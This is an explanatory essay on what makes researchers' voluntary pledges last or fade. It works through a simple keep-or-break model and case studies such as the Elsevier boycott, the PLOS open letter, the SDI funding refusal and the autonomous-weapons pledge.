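# What makes voluntary commitments by researchers bind or fade over time

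## What a researcher's commitment is, and what it means for one to bind or fade

A researcher's commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about the signer's own future conduct. Researchers have promised not to build autonomous weapons, not to publish with a particular firm, to stop a line of experiments, or to walk out on an employer if enough colleagues do the same. Courts don't enforce most of these promises, yet some last for decades, while others lapse within months. The usual explanations for the difference are the wording of the promise, whether anyone checks that it is kept, what a signer stands to lose or gain by breaking it, and who else has signed or supports it.

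### Pledges and petitions

Many open letters about artificial intelligence are petitions, which ask someone else to act, rather than pledges. One example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signers. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can go ahead safely and strong public support for it. More than 71,000 people have signed, and by signing they promised nothing about their own work. An engineer at an AI company could sign the statement and go on to train a larger model without breaking a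 promise. In the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, called it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", and only someone with the power to require such measures can act on that proposal.

A person can promise not to work on a particular kind of system, as signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) did, and can keep or break that promise whatever governments do.

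John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* marks the difference in what is now the standard way in philosophy of language. It separates directives, by which a speaker tries to get a hearer to do something, from commissives, by which a speaker commits to a future course of action. A request is a directive and a pledge is a commissive. Both are meant to make the world match the words, and Searle would have liked to put them in a single category, which would have been more elegant. He couldn't, because a request does not necessarily oblige the hearer, and a promise is not necessarily an attempt to get oneself to do something.

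A text is a pledge if its signers commit to act themselves, and a petition if they ask someone else to act. Signers who write "we call for" have not committed to doing anything further, even though the subject is "we". A petition can also be labelled a pledge. On the website of a 2026 campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a link marked "pledge" leads to a form whose signers "call for a global slowdown through international agreements", and the organisers plan to deliver the signatures to lawmakers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Pacing the Frontier, in which employees of AI companies urged Washington to act, which makes it a petition too. A single letter can contain both requests to others and commitments by its signers, and only the commitments are pledges.

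Famous names strengthen a petition, but they do not necessarily make a commitment more meaningful. Prince Harry, for example, could very easily keep a promise not to build superintelligence. This is an extreme case of a selection effect, in which signers might have acted as promised anyway, so their compliance does not show that the pledge bound them. A milder version occurs whenever the people who sign already disliked the work.

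### Who can hold the signer to it

An ordinary promise has a recipient, who can demand that it be kept or release the person who made it. A public pledge usually has no such recipient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) recounts Thomas Hobbes's view that a promise to oneself does not bind, because "he that can bind, can release", and a person who can release himself at will is not bound. Some recent philosophers disagree. Kyle Fruh argues that oaths are a distinct kind of voluntary obligation that has no counterparty, and Alida Liberman treats oaths and vows as resolutions that admit no exceptions.

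The lack of a recipient has practical effects, whoever is right about the morality. No particular person has the standing to complain of a broken pledge or to release a signer who has good reasons for leaving. The other signers come closest to having that standing. On Margaret Gilbert's theory, which the encyclopedia also covers, a promise is a joint commitment in which each party is answerable to the rest. That theory fits several thousand strangers who filled in a web form less well than it fits a group of colleagues who promise one another to stop work together.

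### People, companies and states

Individuals, companies and states all make commitments of this kind, and some lessons about one apply to the others. In *How International Law Works* (2008), which the political scientist Thompson summarises, Andrew Guzman argues that even selfish states often comply with international law because they fear that others will stop cooperating in return, punish them, or not trust them next time. Researchers and companies can have all of these fears.

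Conscience binds firms less reliably than it binds people. A person who changes jobs still carries the promise and any unease about breaking it, though the temptation to break it can change. A promise never to do military work is easy to keep at a university with no military contracts, and may be hard to keep at the next employer. When a firm changes management, the promise stays with the firm but the people who made it leave. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed at a summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before and during training. A later chief executive of any of these companies could regard that as a predecessor's promise. A chief scientist who signs as an individual does not commit the laboratory, and staff who leave a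 laboratory are not bound by its promise in their next jobs.

States often make political commitments, which they mean to honour but which create no legal obligation. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* notes that such commitments still carry moral and political incentives to comply. A new government may weigh those incentives differently from the one that made the promise. States are few and hard to replace, but if a single researcher refuses a project, the employer may give it to somebody else. This is one reason researchers care so much about who else has signed.

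### Four ways a pledge can end

Signers fulfil a pledge by doing what they promised, or by keeping to it until its term runs out. Only a pledge with an end can be fulfilled, so someone can fulfil a promise to suspend an experiment for a year but can only keep to a promise never to build a certain weapon.

A breach is an act that the pledge's text rules out, committed while the pledge still applies. It happens on a particular date, and somebody may witness it. A breach doesn't necessarily end the pledge, since a signer can break it once, apologise and return to it, and the other signers may carry on as before.

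A pledge lapses silently when people stop keeping it, reporting on it or mentioning it, but nobody withdraws it. The signature page may stay up for years. Silent lapses are hard to date and easy to miss, so anyone who counts only breaches will overestimate how well pledges last.

Withdrawal is an open statement that the signer no longer holds to the pledge. The campaign site *Do not accept* gives Anthropic as an example. The company had committed to pausing development that it could not make safe, and in 2026, by the site's account, it dropped the pause because pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. Withdrawing gives critics a date and a quotation to cite, so signers are tempted to lapse quietly instead. This is a pity, because an open withdrawal at least lets the other signers know that they can no longer count on the one who left.

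### A simple model of keeping and breaking

At time *t*, the signer keeps the pledge if

B(t) < I + p(t) × S(t) + V(t)

B is the gain from breaking the pledge: the extra pay, the funding or the more interesting project, minus the signer's outside option. The outside option is the best job, funding or income the signer could have while keeping the pledge, or after leaving an employer over it, so a better outside option makes B smaller. I is the discomfort a signer feels at breaking their word, even if nobody ever finds out.

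The probability that others detect a breach is p, and S is the penalty if they do, such as a damaged reputation or a forfeited deposit. The expected penalty is p × S. V is the value to the signer of colleagues' continued restraint, and the signer loses it if the breach leads them to give up too. All of these are the signer's own estimates, so someone who wrongly believes that nobody is watching will act as though p were zero.

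These ingredients appear in old philosophical accounts of promising. In the passages that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, Hobbes held that promises get their binding force from fear of the consequences of breaking them, which is p × S. David Hume put interest first, since each person gains from a scheme in which everyone keeps their promises, and added a moral sentiment that grows up alongside it. Interest and moral sentiment correspond roughly to V and I.

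The inequality also gives "bind" a more exact meaning. If B is zero or negative, because the signer dislikes the forbidden work or has no offer to do it, the signer keeps the pledge but would have behaved the same way without it. This is the selection effect again. A pledge binds only when B is positive and the part of the right-hand side that the pledge itself created is larger than B. Durability is how long signers keep a pledge, and what share of them do, while they would gain something by breaking it. A pledge fades as the right-hand side shrinks, even if nobody has yet had a reason to break it.

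Joseph Raz's account of promises raises a serious philosophical objection to this weighing. He argued that a promise gives a person a reason to perform and also a reason to disregard most considerations against performing. A signer who thinks this way never compares B with anything. The model can represent such a person only by making I enormous, which predicts the right behaviour but misdescribes the reasoning behind it. The model better describes signers who reconsider their commitment when a large offer arrives, and institutions, which reconsider theirs all the time.

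A hypothetical researcher has promised not to work on a certain kind of system and values everything in thousands of dollars a year.

| | Year one | Year four |
|---|---|---|
| B, gain from breaking | 60 | 80 |
| I, discomfort | 30 | 30 |
| p, chance of detection | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| S, penalty if detected | 80 | 80 |
| V, value of keeping others in | 20 | 20 |
| I + p × S + V | 90 | 66 |
| Result | Keeps the pledge | Breaks it |

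In year one the expected penalty is 0.5 × 80 = 40, so the right-hand side is 90, which is more than the gain of 60. By year four a rival has raised its offer, which increases the gain to 80, and the organisers have stopped checking what signers do, which cuts the expected penalty to 16 and the right-hand side to 66. Neither change alone would have made the gain exceed the right-hand side. With the better offer and the old checking, the gain would be 80 and the right-hand side 90. With the old offer and no checking, they would be 60 and 66.

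The researcher has not become a worse person, since I is the same in both years. To make the pledge bind in year four, the organisers could raise the chance of detection from 0.2 to 0.4, which brings the right-hand side to 82. If they left detection at 0.2, they would need a penalty above 150, nearly twice the original.

### What could strengthen or weaken a pledge

Monitoring affects p, and S makes up most of what a signer loses by defecting. The effect of specificity, meaning how exactly the text identifies the promised act, is less obvious because it changes several terms at once. If a pledge rules out "harmful" research, outsiders may know exactly what a signer is doing and still be unable to show that it breaches the pledge. The signer can also interpret the word loosely in private, and feel comfortable about work that a more specific pledge would have forbidden.

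Conditional pledges work through V. They take effect only if a stated event occurs, such as a set number of others signing. A project proposal of May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, explores one for researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose models. The researchers, not their employers, would promise to pause. They would give up almost nothing until the condition is met, and after that nobody would have to stop alone. The weakness is that departures can spread. In the rescued version of year four, the researcher stays by a margin of only 2. If a few colleagues leave and V drops from 20 to 15, the researcher leaves too, which lowers V for everyone who remains.

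Institutional backing means that an employer, funder, union, professional body or government writes the promise into its own rules. It can raise p and S, and it can also reduce what a person gives up by keeping the promise. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that staff at Google DeepMind's London office will soon vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 employees, and that its organisers want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. A researcher who can refuse a project and keep the job has much less to gain by breaking a promise not to work on it.

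Pay has the opposite effect, through B, and it can change quickly. Changed circumstances are harder to classify. A new rival, a war or a scientific result may raise B, lower V, or persuade signers that the promise no longer serves its purpose, in which case I falls too. Some commitments anticipate this with an escape clause, which lets signers suspend or leave the commitment under stated conditions. Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause, as the campaign site reports it, is an argument about V: if rivals will race ahead whatever the company does, its own restraint doesn't keep anyone else in the commitment.

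## How often researchers keep their pledges: the measured cases

Almost nobody checks whether researchers did what they promised. The best count covers the Cost of Knowledge, a boycott of the Dutch publisher Elsevier that began in January 2012, after the mathematician Timothy Gowers criticised the company in a blog post. Signers objected to Elsevier's prices, its sale of journals in large bundles, and its attempts to restrict the free exchange of research. They could promise not to publish in its journals, not to referee for them, and not to do editorial work for them.

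### The Cost of Knowledge boycott

By 2016 nearly 16,000 people had signed the Elsevier boycott, and more than 80% of them had promised not to publish with the company. In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) checked whether signers had kept that promise. They studied chemistry and psychology, with about 500 "won't publish" signers in each, and pieced together publication lists from Google Scholar, ResearchGate, personal websites and similar sources. The creator of the boycott's website gave them the dates of the signatures. Most of the recent Elsevier papers show when the journal received them, so the researchers could usually tell whether a signer had submitted a paper before or after signing. When they couldn't tell, they gave the signer the benefit of the doubt.

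| What the signers did after signing | Share of sample |
|---|---|
| Unidentifiable | 21% |
| Published nothing, as far as anyone could tell | 19% |
| Published at least once with Elsevier | 23% |
| Published only elsewhere | 37% |

Among identifiable signers who published anything, the breach rate is 23 / (23 + 37), or 38%. This excludes signers who published nothing, because they had no chance to break a promise about publishing, and unidentifiable signers, because nobody knows what they did. Of all chemistry signers, 29% published with Elsevier, compared with 17% of all psychology signers.

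Heyman and colleagues thought the 38% figure was too pessimistic, mainly because many signers did not choose the journal. In the fields they studied, the first or last author usually decides where to submit a paper, and signers were middle authors 65% of the time in chemistry and 46% in psychology. These papers still break the pledge as written, because a co-author can refuse to be named, but refusing means quarrelling with colleagues and losing credit for the work. A few signers noted when they signed that they might not always choose the journal.

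The gap between the fields may also arise because chemists had more co-authors who hadn't signed the pledge. If each signer who broke the pledge did so with only one paper, about 10% of chemistry signers (29% × 0.35) and 9% of psychology signers (17% × 0.54) broke it while in a position where they probably chose the journal. Some signers must have had several Elsevier papers, so both figures are probably too low. But they suggest that chemists were not much more willing than psychologists to break the pledge.

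Other signers may have made honest mistakes. Some may not have realized that Elsevier owns Cell Press, which publishes *Cell* and *Neuron*, because it was once independent and its journals don't look like Elsevier's. Others might reasonably have thought that the boycott didn't cover Elsevier's fully open-access journals.

The 38% figure may also be too low. It leaves out papers that Elsevier journals rejected or were still considering, although submitting one shows the same willingness to break the pledge. It also covers only publishing, not the other two promises, on refereeing and editing.

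Some signers had to do very little to keep the pledge. Yarkoni (2016), a psychology researcher who signed in 2012, reported that avoiding Elsevier had two or three times meant thinking a little longer about where to send a manuscript. Yarkoni had also refereed for Elsevier twice, both times because the paper built heavily on Yarkoni's work and the editor was unlikely to find another suitable reviewer. Those reviews would be two breaches under a strict count, although Yarkoni was plainly still keeping the pledge.

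### From four years to ten

Heyman and colleagues wondered what share of signers would still be keeping the pledge after ten years. The simplest projection assumes that the same fraction of the remaining signers breaks it every year. If 62% are still keeping it after four years, the yearly survival rate *s* satisfies *s*⁴ = 0.62, so *s* = 0.887 and about 11% of the remaining signers break the pledge each year. After ten years, 0.887¹⁰, or about 30%, would never have broken it.

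Signers in the study had at most four years in which to break their pledge. Most had nearly that long, since the boycott passed 10,000 signatures on 23 April 2012, according to *The "Cost of Knowledge" boycott trajectory* (2012). If the average was three and a half years, the yearly rate of breaking the pledge rises to 13%, and the share of signers still keeping it after ten years falls to about a quarter.

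A much bigger problem is the assumption that the rate stays constant. Signers with the most to gain from an Elsevier paper will tend to break the pledge early, which leaves a more committed group and lowers the rate. The rate could also rise as people forget what they signed or move to a department that cares more about particular journals. We can't tell which happened from a single measurement at four years.

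A promise that falls due every year gives a better idea of the shape. Members of Giving What We Can, a charity in the effective altruism movement, pledge to give 10% of their income to charities that do a great deal of good, and many of them record their gifts on its website. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted this curve to the share of members who record any donation *t* years after pledging:

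P(t) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × (1 − 0.48)^t

In their first year, 59% of members record a donation, falling to 44% in the second year and 36% in the third. After five years the share is about 29%, and it hardly falls any further. Most members who stop recording donations do so early. An earlier evaluation missed this because it used the average amount given per member, which held steady as the remaining donors gave more.

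The pledge doesn't require members to record their gifts, so the records can miss some. In a survey about donations in 2023, only about 10% of the members who had recorded nothing that year replied, and slightly more than half of those said they had given. Whitfield's team then followed up with 50 of the people who hadn't replied. Six of them reported giving zero, and two others said they had given but couldn't say clearly how much. If the six are typical of the members who neither recorded a gift nor replied to the survey, only about 40% of all members gave to highly effective charities in 2023.

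Six people is a tiny sample, and not all of the non-givers had broken their pledge. Most of those who answered the second survey either had too little income or meant to give again later, and a pledge of 10% of income requires nothing from someone who earns nothing. Still, this looks a lot like silent lapse on a large scale, since the charity continued to count these people as active pledgers. The *EA Survey 2018 Series* found, more encouragingly, that people who pledged long ago were as likely to be keeping their pledge as recent signers. But it only covered people who still cared enough about the movement to fill in its survey.

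The Elsevier figures look very different if the boycott followed a curve of this shape. Suppose some signers would never break the pledge, and 48% of the others still keeping it break it each year. For 62% of all signers to still be keeping the pledge after four years, the committed group would have to be 59% of signers.

| Years after signing | Still keeping it, constant 11% a year | Still keeping it, committed core |
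|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 80% |
| 4 | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 30% | 59% |

Both projections fit the only available measurement, but under one, twice as many signers are still keeping the pledge after ten years as under the other. The actual number is probably somewhere in between. Academics are still tempted to break the pledge after the first few years, and a signer who writes enough papers with enough co-authors will eventually have one in an Elsevier journal.

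A second count would settle much of this, and the signers' names and publications are public, but nobody seems to have made one. *Evaluating the Cost of Knowledge 6 years on*, an online note by a supporter of publishing reform, reports more than 18,000 signatures. It includes a complaint that some well-meaning people didn't follow through, but no estimate of how many.

### The Public Library of Science letter

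The Elsevier boycott ruled out only one publisher, but an earlier pledge ruled out most life science journals. In 2000 the biomedical scientists Harold Varmus, Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen circulated an open letter under the name Public Library of Science. According to the text that the organisation, now called PLOS, has kept online, signers promised that, "beginning in September 2001", they would publish in, edit or review for, and personally subscribe to only journals that allowed free distribution of their research reports through public archives within six months of publication.

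The letter was partly a threat. If enough scientists signed, publishers would have to change their policies, and the signers would have plenty of journals to choose from by September 2001. More than 26,000 people signed in the first ten months. Most journals did not agree to the terms, but a few good ones did, including the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the *British Medical Journal* and *Genome Biology*.

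On 31 August 2001, the day before the promise took effect, Public Library of Science (2001) wrote to the signers, acknowledging that the complying journals couldn't accommodate all the work signers needed to publish. The organisers asked everyone to "make every effort" to use those journals and, where that wasn't feasible, to choose the available option closest to the letter's terms. Knight (2001) reported in *Nature* that the organisers admitted too few journals had complied for the boycott to take full effect at once.

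The organisers relaxed the pledge rather than breaking or withdrawing it. They changed "only" to "preferably" but left the original text up for more people to sign. Russo's *New Adventures in Science Publishing* notes that the number of signatures had passed 28,000 by the end of 2001. The total eventually reached nearly 34,000. Several thousand scientists therefore signed the original pledge after the organisers had relaxed it.

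No count of compliance seems to exist, and a fair one would be hard to make, because a biologist who published in a subscription journal in October 2001 was breaking the letter's text but quite possibly following the organisers' advice. Some signers were stricter than the advice. Michael Ashburner, a Cambridge geneticist and one of the organisers, told Davis (2001), in *27,000 scientists support challenge to restrictive journals*, that he would decline any invitation to publish through Elsevier. But the boycott as a whole failed. "They called our bluff," Eisen said of the publishers in Mother Jones' *Steal This Research Paper!* He had just been hired at Berkeley, where colleagues warned him that he would never get tenure unless he published in a more traditional way.

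In the previous section's inequality, B was enormous. For a young biologist, keeping the promise to the letter could mean giving up nearly every journal that hiring committees respected, and the publishers could see that most signers wouldn't do it. The founders then tried to make the promise easier to keep. They raised a $9 million grant, hired editors from *Cell*, *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and in October 2003 launched *PLOS Biology*, an open-access journal intended to be as selective as its competitors. Eisen did get tenure, with a laboratory that publishes only in open-access journals.

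### The Nature Machine Intelligence boycott

In April 2018 Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, organised a statement by AI researchers against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature planned to launch the following January. Signers stated that they would not submit to, review for or edit for the journal. Dietterich told Retraction Watch that the aim was to prevent "the establishment of an expensive closed-access journal" in machine learning. The statement went online on a Saturday and had 2,160 signatures by Tuesday morning. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) excerpts a report in *Science* that gives a total of about 3,000 by 15 May.

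The journal launched anyway. Nobody appears to have measured how many signers kept the pledge. This is surprising because the promise not to publish there would be much easier to check than the Elsevier boycott. There is only one journal to search, and it published nothing before the pledge, so earlier papers can't be miscounted as violations. Refereeing would be harder to check because reviewers are usually anonymous.

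Most signers probably did stay away, because they were giving up little. The field already had a prestigious free journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which grew out of a similar protest in 2001, when the editorial board of the subscription journal *Machine Learning* resigned. The major machine learning conferences were also free to read. A researcher could spend a whole career in the field without wanting to publish in the new journal. Even if a count found that 97% of signers had kept this pledge, that would not show that it bound people better than the Public Library of Science letter did.

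### Easy promises and willing signers

In the 1990s, some political scientists observed that states mostly comply with treaties despite hardly any enforcement, and concluded that enforcement doesn't matter much. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with an analogy in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* A school district cuts orchestra rehearsals, and its orchestras switch to easier music. A member of its school board counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She finds equally few in both and mistakenly concludes that rehearsals are useless.

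States also choose which commitments to make. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much states have to change their behaviour from what they would have done without it, and they argue that most treaties are shallow. Deeper treaties give states more to gain from cheating, so they need heavier penalties. In their model of two states with 100% tariffs, the threat of a two-period return to high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent return can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Companies' climate targets are shallow in the same sense when the companies were already on course to meet them.

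The three publishing pledges also differ in depth. The Public Library of Science letter committed signers to a great deal and largely failed. The Elsevier boycott required less, and most signers who published kept to it. The machine learning boycott required very little. This ordering is what Downs and colleagues would predict, though three cases, only one with a proper count, can't establish a general rule.

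Who chooses to make a promise matters, as well as how much the promise asks for. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) compares measuring a treaty's effect to running a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. Those who take it already differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups' health afterwards reveals little about the drug. She studies Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signers promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signers had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signers in 76%.

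Von Stein concludes that the treaty, despite its apparent power, mostly screened for countries that were already willing to comply and did little itself to constrain them. The share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. In the years between that drop and signing, they behaved much like countries that had already signed, other measured factors being equal. The Fund tends to encourage countries to sign once they have removed their restrictions.

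Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objected that a treaty can both select governments and change their behavior. Only governments that expect to comply will sign, but signing also stakes their reputation, so they will try harder to comply when tempted not to. Governments may also have dropped their restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused that early change too. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and von Stein's method reduced that estimate to 13. Simmons and Hopkins examined von Stein's model and found that most of the drop came from other modelling choices and only about 4 points from selection. They then compared signers with similar non-signers and found an effect close to the original estimate.

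The statistical dispute is hard to judge from outside, but Simmons and Hopkins are clearly right that a commitment can both screen and constrain the people who make it. Evidence that willing people signed a pledge doesn't show that the pledge had no effect on them.

### Separating binding from selection

Because of selection, the 38% for Elsevier could also make the pledge look either more or less effective than it was. Suppose that Elsevier publishes a quarter of the papers in some field, and that researchers who haven't signed anything ignore who the publisher is. A chemist who writes eight papers in four years then has a 90% chance (1 − 0.75⁸) of publishing with Elsevier at least once, while a psychologist who writes two has a 44% chance. A breach rate of 38% would be a remarkable success if most signers were like the chemist, but barely distinguishable from having no pledge if most were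 like the psychologist.

Giving What We Can surveyed its pledgers, and Whitfield estimates from the answers that about 33% of the money they give would not have been given without the organisation. The other two-thirds looks like kept promises but would have gone to charity anyway. For the largest donors, the 33% figure falls to 14%. These estimates depend on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done, and on an assumption that the organisation had half as much influence on members who didn't answer. They also include the effect of everything the organisation does, not only the pledge.

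A better comparison would use publication records to match each signer of the Elsevier boycott with a non-signer of the same field, seniority and output who had published equally often with Elsevier before 2012, and then follow both. For example, if 60% of each group published with Elsevier in the four years before the boycott, and 38% of signers and 55% of non-signers did so in the four years after it, the 17-point difference would be attributed to the pledge.

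If signers had been moving away from Elsevier for years before they signed, that would point to selection. Simmons and Hopkins's reply about governments wouldn't apply here, since nobody in 2009 was preparing to sign a web form that appeared in 2012. If signers kept avoiding Elsevier when the temptation to publish there grew, while similar non-signers did not, that would be good evidence that the promise was binding them. The temptation might grow, for instance, when researchers came up for tenure or joined a group that usually published with Elsevier.

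None of this fully accounts for people who signed because they had turned against Elsevier in January 2012, and whose behaviour would have changed then even without a pledge. The cleanest solution is to choose at random whom to invite to sign. Researchers could take 2,000 chemists who all know about the boycott, invite a random half to sign, and later compare the two halves, counting everyone whether or not they signed. If 20% of the invited chemists sign, none of the others do, and the rate of publishing with Elsevier is 4 percentage points lower in the invited half, then signing reduced that rate by about 20 points among those who signed because of the invitation. This assumes that the invitation had no effect on the people who turned it down. Nobody seems to have tried this with a researchers' pledge, although it would require little more than sending emails and waiting a few years.

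## How the wording of the promised act affects whether it lasts

Heyman and colleagues could count breaches of the Elsevier boycott because its signers had named a company and listed what they would not do for it. If the signers had promised to "support fair publishing" instead, nobody could have counted breaches, and even the signers would have had trouble telling whether they had kept their word.

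Someone who has promised not to do a named act knows when the promise applies, ideally while there is still time to refuse. Colleagues can also recognise the act if they see it.

The model from the first section illustrates how much vagueness can matter. In year one, the hypothetical researcher weighed a gain of 60 against a right-hand side of 90. Suppose the text is so vague that observers could prove a breach in only 30% of the cases they notice. Then p drops from 0.5 to 0.15, the expected penalty from 40 to 12, and the right-hand side to 62, which is just enough for the researcher to keep the pledge. But a researcher who badly wants the job may also decide that the promise didn't really cover it. If that lowers the discomfort by a tenth, from 30 to 27, the right-hand side falls to 59 and the researcher breaks the pledge.

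### The parts of a pledge

A pledge's text has up to six parts. The actor is whoever makes the promise and the capacity in which they make it. The act is what they promise to do or not do, and the object is what the act would be done to. The duration is how long the promise runs. A trigger is an event that makes an obligation take effect, and exceptions are cases the signers exclude in advance.

A promise can be precise in one part and vague in another. In 2018 dozens of AI and robotics experts boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its reported work with a defence firm. According to Meyer (2018), in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*, KAIST then promised to do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The promise is clear about who is bound, but it gives only one example of research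 counter to human dignity and leaves KAIST to decide what else counts.

The table takes apart three pledges that scientists and engineers have signed in large numbers.

| | Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985 | Never Again, 2016 | Autonomous weapons, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Science and engineering faculty | Employees of technology organisations based in the US | Individuals and organisations |
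| Act | Not soliciting or accepting | Not helping to create; also advocating, speaking out and, if necessary, resigning | Not participating in or supporting |
| Object | The programme's funds | US government databases for targeting people by race, religion or national origin | Development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons |
| Duration | None stated | None stated | None stated, though the signers give the lack of laws as their reason |
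| Trigger | None | For resigning: an employer forces the signer to misuse data | None |
| Exceptions | None | None | None |

### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles, which led to a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Physics Today reported in July 1985 that David Wright, a postdoc at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, had started a campaign against taking SDI money. They joined forces with two physicists at the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman. Their joint pledge commits signers "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" (reproduced in full in Thomsen 2018, *The Strategic Defense Initiative*). *After the Boycott* (Nadis 1988) reports that more than 7,000 American scientists and engineers had signed by the end of 1987, including 57%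 of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments.

Refusing SDI grants was a very good choice of act to promise, because nobody solicits a grant by accident, and a grant has a date, a sum and a recipient. In the text, the signers also explained that researchers who took the money would lend their institution's name to the programme and help to make it politically acceptable. Since they objected to this endorsement as well as to the weapon, a signer couldn't excuse their own SDI project as harmless basic research.

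Yet nobody seems to have compared the boycott's signers with the recipients of SDI grants. Nadis quotes a spokesman for the SDI office who claimed in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". His claim is weak evidence about whether signers complied, since the office could have filled its laboratories with people who never signed. But James Ionson, who ran the office's university programme, said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one, which suggests that he had some trouble recruiting first-rate scientists.

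The individual refusals that Nadis describes are hard to attribute to the pledge. Two of the Cornell professors, Andy Ruina and Zellman Warhaft, took no military money, so a promise to refuse SDI money would have required nothing more of them. Other faculty were more tempted. In 1985, the head of electrical engineering at Cornell told Physics Today that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts.

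The choice of verb also affected who could meaningfully sign. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories explained to Nadis that most staff at government and industry laboratories don't have to solicit funds, so a promise not to would have been meaningless. Promising not to do the work would have been the same as quitting. About 2,100 of these scientists instead signed a letter asking Congress to limit the programme, which didn't commit them to anything. The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, a set of ethics cases, raises the same problem about students, with the question of whether it is misleading for someone who had no plans to apply for any funding to forswear SDI funding.

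### The Never Again pledge

After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, a group of technology workers drafted a pledge not to help build a registry of Muslims. *US software designers and tech workers take a pledge to refuse creation* (South Asia Citizens Wire, 2016) reproduces the text. According to the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, the pledge had about 60 signatures on the day of its release and nearly 3,000 when signing closed. The organisers deliberately made it specific. In neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers*, they explain that they wrote an "action-oriented pledge" and verified the signatures by hand because empty gestures can keep people from doing anything real.

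The best feature of the Never Again pledge, which technology workers signed in 2016, is that signers decided in advance how to respond to a misuse of data. An employee afraid of losing their income therefore doesn't have to come up with a plan on the spot. Signers would first try to correct the misuse with colleagues and managers, and speak out if that failed. Those with the authority to do so would use every legal defence, and those without it would resign rather than comply.

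Several parts of the pledge are less strict than they look. The signers themselves judge whether a use of data is "illegal or unethical", and they have to resign only if the organisation forces them to take part. An engineer whose colleagues are building the database can therefore speak out and keep the job. In the preamble, signers refuse to facilitate mass deportations, but the list of commitments covers only databases that target people by race, religion or national origin. A signer who remembers the preamble will probably think the pledge covers a deportation database that sorts people by immigration status, while one who checks the list may not.

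Within days of the pledge, Apple, Google and Uber all said they would not help build a Muslim registry. No such registry followed, so few signers can have faced the choice described in the pledge's central clause. As with the SDI pledge, there appears to be no count of who kept it.

### What it means to "support" an autonomous weapon

When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced its pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it. By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures and was still open to new ones. The institute's list of signers includes all three co-founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, and Jeff Dean, then a head of AI research at Google. Google DeepMind also signed as an organisation.

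The pledge's signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. "Participate" is fairly clear, but "support" is much harder to apply to someone whose employer later supplies AI to a military. Google, for example, dropped its own ban on weapons work and now supplies AI to the Pentagon under a 2026 contract. These decisions don't show that any signer has breached the pledge. That depends on what the signer did and what "support" means.

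On a lenient reading, "support" means help aimed at such a weapon, like funding or advising a project that the signer knows will produce one. Someone who improves a general-purpose model would be supporting only the model, and customers would be responsible for what they build with it. The wording gives this reading some backing, since the drafters ruled out one kind of weapon when they could have ruled out all military AI.

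On a strict reading, "support" must cover something that "participate in" does not, most obviously indirect help. A signer who learns that their company's model may end up choosing targets and keeps improving it is helping indirectly. To keep the promise, that signer would have to find out what the contract allows, object, and perhaps leave.

| What the signer does | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
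|---|---|---|
| Writes targeting software for a weapon that fires without human approval | Breach | Breach |
| Runs the company and approves a contract that permits such a weapon | Breach only if the signer expects the customer to build one | Breach |
| Improves a general model under a contract that permits such a weapon | No breach | Breach, once the signer knows |
| Improves a general model under a contract that forbids such a weapon | No breach | No breach, if the company can enforce the ban |
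| Builds software that recommends targets for a person to approve | No breach | Depends on whether the approval is a formality |

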